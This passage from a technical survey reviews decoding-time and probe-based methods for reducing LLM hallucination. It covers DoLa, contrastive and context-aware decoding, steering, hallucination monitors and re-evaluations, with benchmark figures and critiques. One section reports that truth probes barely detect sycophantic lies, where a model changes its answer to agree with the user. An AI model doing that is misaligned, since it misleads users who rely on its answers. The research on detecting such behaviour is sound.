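For the 33B model, the two-model contrast looks far more truthful, but it made the model decline most questions. The prompt suggested "I have no comment" as a reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the contrast boosted this phrase because the 33B model follows instructions better than the 7B model. The gain in the "both" column is also doubtful, because only for the two-model contrast do the figures equal the product of the two averages beside them. If all the uninformative replies were truthful, as refusals are, the actual share of answers that were both truthful and informative would be about 26.5% for the 33B model, lower than with ordinary decoding.

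DoLa had the opposite effect on the same model. The model answered far more questions, and the share of false answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6%. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it had declined to comment without DoLa, but with DoLa it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the grader marked false. The paper describes DoLa as consistently improving truthfulness, but that holds for only three of the four model sizes.

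TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which most later papers use. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model rates the best true answer above all the false ones, and its MC2 score is the share of probability assigned to the true answers. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 from 25.6% to 32.2% and its MC2 from 40.6% to 63.8%, but half of the MC2 gain came from omitting the final softmax when scoring answers. With the softmax included, MC2 was 52.2%.

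The gains were smaller on FACTOR, where a model must pick the factually correct continuation of a passage from four options. Accuracy there rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points. Contrasting with a randomly chosen early layer usually gave worse results than not contrasting at all. With GPT-2 Medium, a small model with 335 million parameters, DoLa cut accuracy on FACTOR's news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%, perhaps because such a small model has too little factual knowledge for it to differ between layers. DoLa increased the time to generate each token by only 1% to 8%.

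### Contrasting with a model trained to be wrong

If an amateur has to be bad in an informative way, one option is to make it bad on purpose. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, fine-tuned a copy of a model on 10,000 questions with false answers. The copy kept its grammar and general abilities but made more factual errors. At each step, their method computes

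$$\beta \log p_{\text{original}}(x) - \log p_{\text{false}}(x)$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the original model, and a plausibility threshold again limits the candidates. The model that answers stays unchanged, but the method does require some training, unlike DoLa.

On Llama2-7B-Chat, an instruction-tuned model, MC1 rose from 37.6% to 46.3%. The comparisons with other amateurs are more instructive than the gain itself:

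| Contrast | MC1 without contrast | MC1 with contrast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13B-Chat minus 7B-Chat | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| 7B-Chat minus itself with a misleading prompt | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| 7B-Chat minus its base model | 37.6% | 41.8% |
| 7B-Chat minus its falsehood-trained copy | 37.6% | 46.3% |

The 13B and 7B chat models have almost identical MC1 scores, so the difference between their predictions contains little information about truth, and subtracting one from the other made results worse. Contrasting with the base model, which scores only 28.7%, helped. The quality of the falsehoods also matters. Fine-tuning on 294 real errors that human experts found in the model's own answers worked at least as well as fine-tuning on 1,000 errors written by ChatGPT, though not as well as 10,000.

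The method modestly improved the accuracy of generated biographies. For this test, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on 3,500 false biographies. FActScore rose from 63.8 to 66.3, while the share of requests the model answered fell from 37.5% to 36.1%. In one example, the method corrected the birth year of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov from 1904 to 1900. Running two models increased latency by a factor of about 1.6.

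Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, added a third model, trained on true answers. Their rule multiplies the original probability by a power of the truthful model's and divides it by a power of the false one's:

$$p(x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{true}}(x)^{\beta}}{p_{\text{false}}(x)^{\gamma}}$$

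For example, when asked for the capital of Pennsylvania, the truthful model favors Harrisburg and the false one favors Honolulu, so both adjustments make Harrisburg more likely. The same Llama 2 model scored 50.7% on MC1. Because the method uses extra factual training as well as the original model's probabilities, this result is weaker evidence of what changing the decoding rule can do by itself.

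### The same model with and without a document

Context-aware decoding serves faithfulness. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many times the country had won. The model answered "Two", which matched its older training data. Their remedy computes the prediction twice, once with the document and once without, and strengthens whatever the document changed:

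$$\text{new logit} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}_{\text{with}} - \alpha\,\text{logit}_{\text{without}}$$

This $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast and is unrelated to the plausibility threshold. Suppose the model gives "Two" 0.8, "Three" 0.1 and "Four" 0.1 without the document, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with it, so "Two" still leads. With $\alpha$ = 1, each word's probability with the document is squared and then divided by its probability without the document, which gives 0.31, 1.60 and 0.10. After these values are rescaled to sum to 1, "Three" has the highest probability, about 0.80.

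The largest gains came where the document contradicted the model's memory. In the NQ-Swap question set, the supporting documents have a random name in place of the right answer, and a model scores only by repeating that name. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. NQ-Swap is a good test of faithfulness to the document, but the answers it counts as correct are false. A user with an unreliable document would want the model to answer from memory instead.

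On the original questions, with unaltered documents, the same model improved from 23.8% to 34.0%. In news summaries, an automatic score of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. But FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, an instruction-tuned model that already used its documents well, dropped from 85.5% to 82.5% on the unaltered questions. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the model having been trained on that dataset. The contrast can thus turn correct answers into wrong ones, a problem that *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) addresses.

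### When the early layers carry too little information

DoLa works only if the early prediction is a plausible but less factual version of the final one. *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 trivia prompts. The early-layer distribution had an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. If all of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 11.76. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also in the full model's top 25.

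This is close to the uniform amateur that Li, Holtzman and colleagues described, and subtracting a uniform amateur changes nothing. DoLa also always selected layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the layers, and layer 0 when they were the lower half. The least developed prediction available diverged most from the final layer's, whether or not the next token involved a fact. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found that DoLa also tended to select the shallowest candidates in the original LLaMA-7B. They instead selected layers by attention, meaning how strongly a layer draws on each earlier token. This raised LLaMA-7B's MC2 score from 56.5% to 62.8% but made almost no difference to Mistral-7B's.

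PruneCD builds a better amateur model by removing a few layers from the middle of the full model and running all the remaining layers. To choose the layers, Yu and colleagues switched off one at a time and selected those whose removal lowered the TruthfulQA score most. In the same 1,000-prompt check, a pruned model had an entropy of 2.27 and shared 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model. The two models run in parallel, so speed fell only from 35.8 to 33.7 tokens per second, compared with 30.8 for DoLa.

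| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Truthful | Informative | TriviaQA, exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 88.9% | 42.0% | 67.0% |
| DoLa | 79.1% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| PruneCD | 92.8% | 85.2% | 67.5% |

PruneCD improves scores much more on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, a large set of ordinary trivia questions, where the gain is half a point. This is partly because models using PruneCD often replied "I have no comment" and briefly explained their uncertainty, which the graders counted as both truthful and informative. The layer selection also relied on TruthfulQA scores, so the other benchmarks are a fairer guide to factual recall. On the smallest model tested, with one billion parameters, PruneCD lowered truthfulness from 73.4% to 66.5%.

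A near-uniform contrast cannot explain DoLa's large shift on TruthfulQA. The repetition penalty is one possible explanation. The prompt contains the words "I have no comment", so a penalty that also covers the prompt would discourage refusals even without the contrast with early layers.

### Adjusting the contrast to the model's uncertainty

The methods above apply the same strength of contrast at every token. Lee, Park and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding*, let it vary. Their rule combines the logits of a stronger and a weaker model as

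$$2\,w_{\text{strong}}\,z_{\text{strong}} - w_{\text{weak}}\,z_{\text{weak}}$$

where the two weights add up to 1 and each model's weight grows with its confidence. With equal weights, this subtracts half of the weaker model's logits. The confidence measure combines the current logits with a running total of those the model gave to the tokens chosen so far, in which older tokens count less.

With the 3B and 1B Llama 3.2 models, the larger model's MC1 rose from 36.8% to 50.1%, compared with 44.4% for an ordinary contrast. With Llama 2, pairing the 13B chat model with the 7B base model raised MC1 by less than two points, from 37.8% to 39.5%, but raised MC2 by almost ten. One weakness is that adding a constant to all of a model's logits changes its weight in the comparison but not its probabilities, so the method assumes both models' logits are on a similar scale.

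*Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies a contrast only at tokens where uncertainty is high and leaves the other tokens unchanged. This saves computation, but it would not correct a falsehood that the model produces with confidence.

### Two methods from 2026

DeLask and DESCAPE still compare predictions from inside one model, but neither simply rewards the largest difference.

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026), Li, You and colleagues found that removing certain deep layers improved accuracy. Their method, DeLask, therefore reverses DoLa's assumption that later layers are more factual, and looks for layers that undo the previous layer's change. It computes a next-token distribution at each layer, takes the change from one layer to the next, and measures the cosine similarity of successive changes. The similarity is 1 when two changes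 point the same way and −1 when they are exactly opposite. If the similarity falls below a threshold (−0.15 worked best), DeLask blends the layer's hidden state with the previous layer's. At the best reported setting, the blending weight is always between 0.497 and 0.5, so in practice DeLask averages the two states.

On LLaMA3-8B, MC1 rose from 39.7% to 41.7% and TriviaQA accuracy from 71.6% to 72.7%. LLaMA2-7B gained 1.5 points on MC1 and one point on TriviaQA. The authors compared five thresholds on TruthfulQA itself, and the four they did not choose raised MC1 by between 0.2 and 1.2 points, so some of the reported MC1 gain may come from tuning. They call the method lightweight but do not report its latency.

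DESCAPE, from Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, begins with a deliberately damaged version of the model, as PruneCD does. The authors switched off the feed-forward part of several neighboring layers at a time, a part that earlier research links to the recall of facts, and found the span whose loss most reduced the probability of correct answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this was layers 12 to 18. The signal for a candidate token $v$ is the familiar log-ratio:

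$$\delta(v) = \log p_{\text{full}}(v) - \log p_{\text{damaged}}(v)$$

DoLa would treat a higher $\delta$ as better. Ryu and colleagues found that factual words have a higher $\delta$ than function words, but that $\delta$ spikes unusually high more often for hallucinated words than for correct ones. DESCAPE therefore adds 0.3 to a candidate's log-probability if $\delta$ lies between 0.5 and 3, and subtracts half of the excess if $\delta$ is above 3, so a $\delta$ of 5 lowers the log-probability by 1.0. A version of beam search then uses these scores. To avoid running the model twice, DESCAPE uses a small probe to estimate $\delta$ from the hidden state and the candidate token, which keeps the added latency to 10% over greedy decoding.

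Asked which Northern European country has had the best scores in the PISA school tests since 2015, Llama-3.1 with greedy decoding named Finland, and with DESCAPE it correctly named Estonia. The overall results, from greedy decoding to DESCAPE, are less even:

| Model | Truthful | Informative | FActScore | TriviaQA, word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% → 62.0% | 69.9% → 78.2% | 47.1 → 67.2 | 54.6 → 55.6 |
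| Mistral-7B | 66.3% → 67.6% | 62.3% → 65.3% | 47.0 → 47.9 | 54.4 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0% → 66.4% | 60.9% → 62.8% | 40.7 → 40.8 | 56.0 → 57.3 |

The 20-point gain in FActScore appears in one model and is almost absent in the other two. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1 gave more informative answers without becoming more truthful. Ordinary beam search accounts for most of the improvement on TriviaQA. It scored 58.4 with Mistral and 56.6 with Qwen, and with Llama-3.1 it did better than DESCAPE, at 58.5. On Natural Questions, a second set of short questions, DESCAPE reduced word overlap with the reference answers in two of the three models, partly because its replies were longer.

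DESCAPE also cannot distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it contains but fails to produce. If a model had no information about Washington's capital, the method would still adjust the scores of the three cities and return one of them. Ryu and colleagues leave it to future work to use the same signal to make a model decline to answer.

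## Steering hidden states and checking text as it is written

DESCAPE uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states, to estimate the gap between two predictions. A probe can also be trained on statements labeled true or false to recognize which are true. Steering methods use such probes to push the hidden states towards those that accompany true statements. Monitors use them, or a second model, to score the text as it is written, so that the system can stop or rewrite whatever looks false. Both uses of a probe depend on it having learned something about truth rather than a feature that correlated with truth in the labeled examples.

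### Adding a truthful direction

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steer a model through its attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Their method has five steps:

1. Join each TruthfulQA question to its true and false reference answers, which gives 5,918 labeled pairs.
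2. Run the pairs through the model, record every head's output at the last token, and train one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones.
3. Select the heads whose probes do best on held-out pairs. In LLaMA-7B the best probe was right 83.3% of the time, and the method used the top 48 heads.
4. For each selected head, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. The result points in the head's truthful direction.
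5. While the model writes, add a scaled copy of that direction to the head's output at every token.

As a formula, leaving out the feed-forward part of the layer:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\left(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

Here $x_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. $P_l^h$ maps the hidden state into the smaller space where head $h$ operates, Att is the head's attention operation, and $Q_l^h$ maps the result back. Steering adds the last term. For selected heads, $\theta_l^h$ is a unit vector in the truthful direction, and for the others it is zero. $\sigma_l^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the $\alpha$ of 15 used for LLaMA-7B, steering moves a selected head's outputs by 3 if their standard deviation along the direction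 is 0.2.

The added vectors are the same for every question. In the Washington example, they contain nothing about Olympia, so they can help only if later layers respond to the shift by using more of the information the model already has about the right answer.

In 2023, steering raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Its truthfulness alone rose more, from 31.6% to 49.1%, which implies that its informativeness fell from about 97% to 89%. With stronger steering, the model replies "I have no comment" more often, and past a certain strength the combined score drops.

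A few hundred labeled examples were enough to find useful directions, far fewer than reinforcement learning from human feedback usually needs. But the examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions. The same directions gave only small gains on other question sets, and when Li, You and colleagues tried the method on LLaMA3-8B, the model's MC1 score fell from 39.7% to 37.1%.

### Whether steering counts as decoding

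Steering changes the hidden state from which the model computes its next-token distributions. This happens before the decoding rule acts, so strictly speaking steering isn't decoding. Researchers often group the two together because steering leaves the trained parameters unchanged, and anyone running the model can adjust the steering strength or switch it off between requests.

That distinction is small, though. Li, Patel and colleagues point out that because the added vector never changes, it can go into the model in advance as a bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its output. Inference is then ordinary decoding from a slightly edited model. The edit also comes from labeled data, as in fine-tuning, so it seems more accurate to call steering a very small trained change to the model. When steering works, it is evidence that the hidden states contain usable information about truth, but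 not that choosing better from the original probabilities would have found the right answer.

### Stopping when a probe raises an alarm

A monitor can read the hidden states without changing them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built one that flags invented names, dates and citations in long answers. For training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet look up each entity on the web and mark it as supported or not. The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and in passages with planted errors, the labeling caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

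The probe gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented entity:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h_i+b)}}$$

where $h_i$ is the token's hidden state near the end of the model, and $w$ and $b$ are what the probe learns. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, since in "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters inside the layers. These alter the model's own output a little, and a penalty during training can keep the change close to zero.

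The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUC | Linear probe, AUC | LoRA probe, AUC | Errors the LoRA probe catches at 10% false alarms |
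| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes' training data included no mathematics, so the last row suggests that they learned something broader than how to spot invented names. The probes' advantage is smaller on short answers, and with Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the plain entropy of the next-token distribution (0.94) beat the linear probe (0.92).

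Running the probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model computes the hidden states anyway, but acting on the results is harder. In a long answer with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, a probe that catches 72% of invented entities and wrongly flags 10% of real ones would find about 14 of the invented ones and flag 8 real ones. A system that stopped at the first alarm would almost never finish an answer like this. Long answers also contain false claims about how real people and places are related, and the probe doesn't reliably detect those.

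Obeso and colleagues had the system abandon its answer to a short SimpleQA question and reply "I don't know" if any token's score passed a threshold. Without the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, so it hallucinated on roughly 56% or more of all questions. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing hallucination meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. In the Washington example, such a monitor could block "Seattle" but could not replace it with "Olympia".

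### Replacing a rejected passage

To correct the answer, a system needs alternatives and a reason to prefer one of them. Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, take the alternatives from the model itself and the reason from a much larger model of the same family. The smaller model writes a chunk of $m$ tokens, and the monitor computes

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s\,\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)}$$

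where $p^*(y_s)$ is the probability that the larger model gives to token $y_s$, and $p(y_s)$ is the smaller model's. The weight $w_s$ is 1 divided by the length of the text so far, so later tokens count slightly less. The chunk stays if $r$ reaches a set fraction of the sum of the weights.

Otherwise the system returns to the start of the chunk and builds a tree. It extends each path with each of the two tokens that the smaller model rates highest, scores the new paths with the same ratio and prunes all but the best few. After $m$ tokens it keeps the path with the highest score, and the smaller model continues from there.

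Suppose the chunk is the single token "Seattle", the required fraction is 0.5, and the larger model gives Seattle 0.10, Olympia 0.85 and Tacoma 0.05. Seattle's ratio is 0.10/0.45, or 0.22, so the monitor rejects it. The two candidates are Seattle and Olympia, and the system picks Olympia because it has the higher ratio, 2.1. Contrastive decoding uses the same ratio. Limiting the candidates to the smaller model's two most probable tokens keeps out absurd ones, but the system then can't pick a correct answer that the smaller model ranks third.

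These are the changes from greedy decoding to monitoring decoding:

| Model and monitor | TruthfulQA, truthful | TriviaQA | Grade-school math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B, with 70B monitor | 38.2% → 44.1% | 64.8% → 72.1% | 24.2% → 27.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, with 70B monitor | 43.6% → 47.1% | 72.4% → 80.8% | 81.4% → 85.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with 27B monitor | 45.5% → 54.7% | 54.0% → 64.6% | 60.9% → 79.9% |

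Informativeness on TruthfulQA hardly fell for any model, so the gains there did not come from models refusing to answer. Generating each token on Llama-2 took 5.7 times as long as with greedy decoding, while four methods that sample or revise whole answers took 9 to 16 times as long.

However, the monitors are about ten times the size of the models they check, so the gains may come from the larger models' own knowledge. Gemma's 19-point gain in math suggests this. Anyone who can run a 70B model as a monitor could have it write the answer instead, but the results table leaves out the larger models' own scores.

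*Token-Guard* (2026) describes a similar loop in which the model checks its own output through scoring, local repair and pruning. The score combines a token's probability with a semantic measure. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), one pair of probes locates invented entities during generation, and another pair grades the model's attempts to correct or retract them. A probe can also rank finished answers.

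### Whether there is one direction for truth

Reusing a probe on a new subject assumes that the model represents truth in much the same way everywhere. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, their probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, such as one that Paris is not in Australia, the same probe had an AUC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it almost always scored false statements above true ones. One plausible explanation is that the early layers encode whether the city and the country belong together, which is the opposite of truth when the statement contains "not". By the middle layers, the probe also separated true negated statements from false ones well.

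Probes can fail on statements harder than those they were trained on. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while one trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. Wording also affects what a probe learns. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, a probe trained on the reworded facts had a direction almost perpendicular to the original probe's in the early and middle layers.

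In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specialized truth directions exist side by side. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user, with an AUC of about 0.55. A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, so a general direction exists, but a probe trained on one kind of example may not find it. Assistant training seems to make probes generalize less well to sycophancy. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements detected it with an AUC of 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model.

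*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers more favorable evidence. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variants and question answering, though a consistent truth direction appeared only in the more capable models.

A failure in these tests could come from the probe or from the hidden states. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by retraining the probe on every altered version of the text. They added typos, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to tell apart as the text grew less like ordinary training data, even for questions that the model answered correctly in their usual form. Negation caused no problem once the probe had trained on negated sentences, which suggests that earlier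 probes failed on negation because their training data was too narrow. *HACK* (2025) found less fragility. Its probes lost under 5% when moved between prompts that lead a model to err despite knowing the answer. Garbled or unusual text may therefore be a bigger problem than a change of prompt.

A detector can also score well for reasons unrelated to truth. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark that tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents. A leading detector had an AUC of 0.73 with Llama-2-7B. A rule that labeled every answer to one type of task as hallucinated, and all others as sound, scored 0.71 because that task produced the most hallucinations. A linear probe scored 0.80 on the same benchmark but 0.51 on a different dataset.

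The choice of training data can reduce such losses. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC below probes trained on short answers when tested on short answers. On long answers, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long ones.

### Checking text from another model

A probe works only on the hidden states of the model it was trained on, but that model and its probe can serve as a detector for errors in text that another model wrote. When Obeso and colleagues tested this with five models, the AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on the detector's own text. Errors by larger models were harder to detect, perhaps because a small detector lacks the information needed to check them.

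*Grounding Probes* (2026) uses a separate observer model for the whole task, so it can monitor commercial models whose hidden states users can't access. Its probes had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.94 on a question-answering set they were not trained on, but did worse on dialogue and summaries. A new observer requires a new probe, and preparing the data for it takes under an hour on one A100 GPU.

### Predicting truth and producing it

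Steering along a direction that predicts truth does not necessarily make answers truer. Ying and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about a thousand questions from SimpleQA Verified. They paired each correct answer with a random wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Directions specific to one domain shifted the difference towards the correct answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction shifted it towards the wrong answer by 0.07.

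Domain-specific steering had almost no effect when the model initially favored the wrong answer. Its largest effect, about 0.10, came when the model was already confident in the right answer. Olympia trails Seattle by 0.12 on this scale, so even the largest average shift would not change the model's answer.

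## Whether the reported gains survive stricter tests

Many of the gains described so far come from models that started with low scores. The researchers who proposed each method usually also chose the benchmark, the grader and the comparisons. Stricter tests since 2025 have found smaller gains on instruction-tuned models, and often none. Some of these tests are too small to rule out a modest improvement.

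### Fifteen methods on newer models

In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Ao Sun compared 15 methods across five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, though not every method on every model. All but one of the models were instruction-tuned. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. Sun applied six controls:

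- training learned methods on data from outside TruthfulQA
- grading with more than one model and more than one grading prompt
- comparing each method with simple changes to temperature and top-p
- rescoring answers of similar length, and answers that were not refusals
- computing confidence intervals
- repeating the evaluation with different random seeds

The main score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all 817 TruthfulQA questions:

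| Method | Score | Change from greedy (95% interval) | Questions won / lost against greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 61.1% | | |
| Temperature 0.3 | 62.1% | +1.0 (−1.6 to +3.5) | 61 / 53 |
| Learned adapter | 59.1% | −2.0 (−4.9 to +1.1) | 72 / 88 |
| Self-critique | 64.1% | +3.1 (+0.5 to +5.6) | 68 / 43 |

The adapter is a small trained network that adjusts the model's logits. In self-critique, the model answers, criticizes its answer and then revises it. Only self-critique has a confidence interval that excludes zero. That result is borderline because its p-value is 0.021, and a standard correction for testing three methods would require one below 0.017.

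Sun concludes that no token-level method significantly improved on greedy decoding on the full benchmark. But among such methods, the full-benchmark results cover only the adapter and a temperature of 0.3. DoLa, steering and contrastive decoding appear in a comparison on 100 questions:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65% | 67% | 58% |
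| Steering, best of three strengths | 68% | 65% | 56% |
| Contrastive decoding | 93% | 61% | 57% |
| Learned adapter | 68% | 72% | 60% |
| Self-critique | 75% | 83% | 71% |

In the smaller test, one percentage point is a single question. On the full benchmark, the adapter's one-point gain became a two-point loss, and the gain from self-critique shrank from 12 points to 3.

### How small an effect the tests could detect

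When two methods answer the same questions, only the questions on which their grades differ affect the comparison. If a method wins $b$ questions and loses $c$ out of $N$, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{N}$$

The standard error for the adapter is √160/817, or about 1.5 percentage points. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 4.3 points. Sun gives a similar smallest detectable difference of 4.8 points, but says in one place that it applies to 817 questions and in another that it applies to 200, and the calculation is consistent with 817.

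If the methods differed at the same rate on 100 questions, the limit would be about 12 points. The small deficits of DoLa and steering in the second table are therefore compatible with a moderate gain, a moderate loss or no effect. But they make it unlikely that either method has an effect close to the 33 points that steering had on Alpaca.

### When caution looks like truthfulness

Contrastive decoding had by far the highest truthfulness in the 100-question comparison but a slightly lower combined score than greedy decoding. When Sun increased the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, truthfulness rose from 84% to 93%, but informativeness fell from 76% to 42% and the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell from 66% to 40%. The stronger contrast made the model more cautious, which removed more useful answers than false ones.

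The weakest contrast had a combined score of 66%, higher than greedy decoding's 59% in the smaller comparison and 61% on the full benchmark. If the sweep used comparable questions and grading, it may have helped, which would contradict Sun's conclusion that no earlier method beat a temperature of 0.3.

### Five ways the measurements misled

The first problem is overlap between training and test questions. When Sun trained the adapter on TruthfulQA data that overlapped with 27% of the test, it appeared to gain 7.5 points. Training on HaluEval instead reduced the gain to one point, which Sun takes as a sign that the adapter had memorized answers. In a second experiment with the same 27% overlap, the adapter scored 1.5 points below greedy decoding. The two results conflict, so the size of the overlap's effect is uncertain.

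The choice of grader made a larger difference. These are scores for greedy decoding and the adapter under three graders:

| Grader | Greedy | Adapter | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B, default prompt | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompt with a rubric | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

Changing the grading prompt alone raised greedy decoding's score by 24 points, more than the reported gain from most methods. Grades are unreliable partly because the grading model may not know the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, using mathematics problems whose answers software can check. On a scale where 1 is perfect, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the true grades was 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it could compare them with the correct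 answer.

Earlier work on TruthfulQA used a more specialized grader, a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on human ratings. It matched human judgments 90–96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training. The 4–10% disagreement rate is still larger than many of the effects in dispute. Grading errors cancel out if they affect both methods equally, but a method that changes the style of answers may also change how often the grader is wrong.

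A missing baseline can make a weak method look useful. In the 100-question comparison, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3 gained two points, more than any learned adapter did. Changes in length and refusals can also distort a result. The adapter's one-point advantage shrank to half a point among answers of similar length, and became a 2.2-point deficit once Sun excluded refusals. Scores also varied by about 1.3 points between random seeds, so a one-point gain could easily be noise.

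Sun also found that the adapter changed about 15% of the 2,946 tokens in a sample. The changes were spread evenly through the answers, and over half were to function words such as "the". This looks more like general interference with the wording than correction of particular facts. Sun trained 43 versions of the adapter with different settings, and their scores stayed within four points of one another.

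### Prompts that make the model reason

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, did better than the token-level methods in most of Sun's tests:

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Self-critique | Chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, TruthfulQA | 61.1% | 64.1% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, HaluEval QA | 36.6% | 37.0% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 75.6% | 75.3% | 81.2% |
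| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 76.1% | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluEval QA | 39.0% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 62.8% | 63.7% | 78.8% |

Chain of thought improved five of the six scores. The adapter lowered all three Llama scores, with a 5.8-point drop on HaluEval, the source of its training data. With Qwen, it raised the TruthfulQA score by 3.9 points and slightly lowered the other two.

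Llama's 73.0% score on TruthfulQA comes from only 200 questions. Critique and revision gained 12.5 points on those questions, four times its gain on the full benchmark, so the 12-point gain from chain of thought may be inflated too. The TriviaQA gains are stronger evidence of better recall, because that benchmark tests knowledge of ordinary facts rather than resistance to misconceptions.

Longer answers do not explain the improvement on TruthfulQA. When Sun told the model to think briefly and reply in one or two sentences, it scored 75.0% with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding. It scored 73.5% when asked to rewrite its answer without first criticizing it, which worked as well as a full critique. When asked to answer and then explain, it scored 59.5%, slightly below greedy decoding.

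### Image models that learned to answer "yes"

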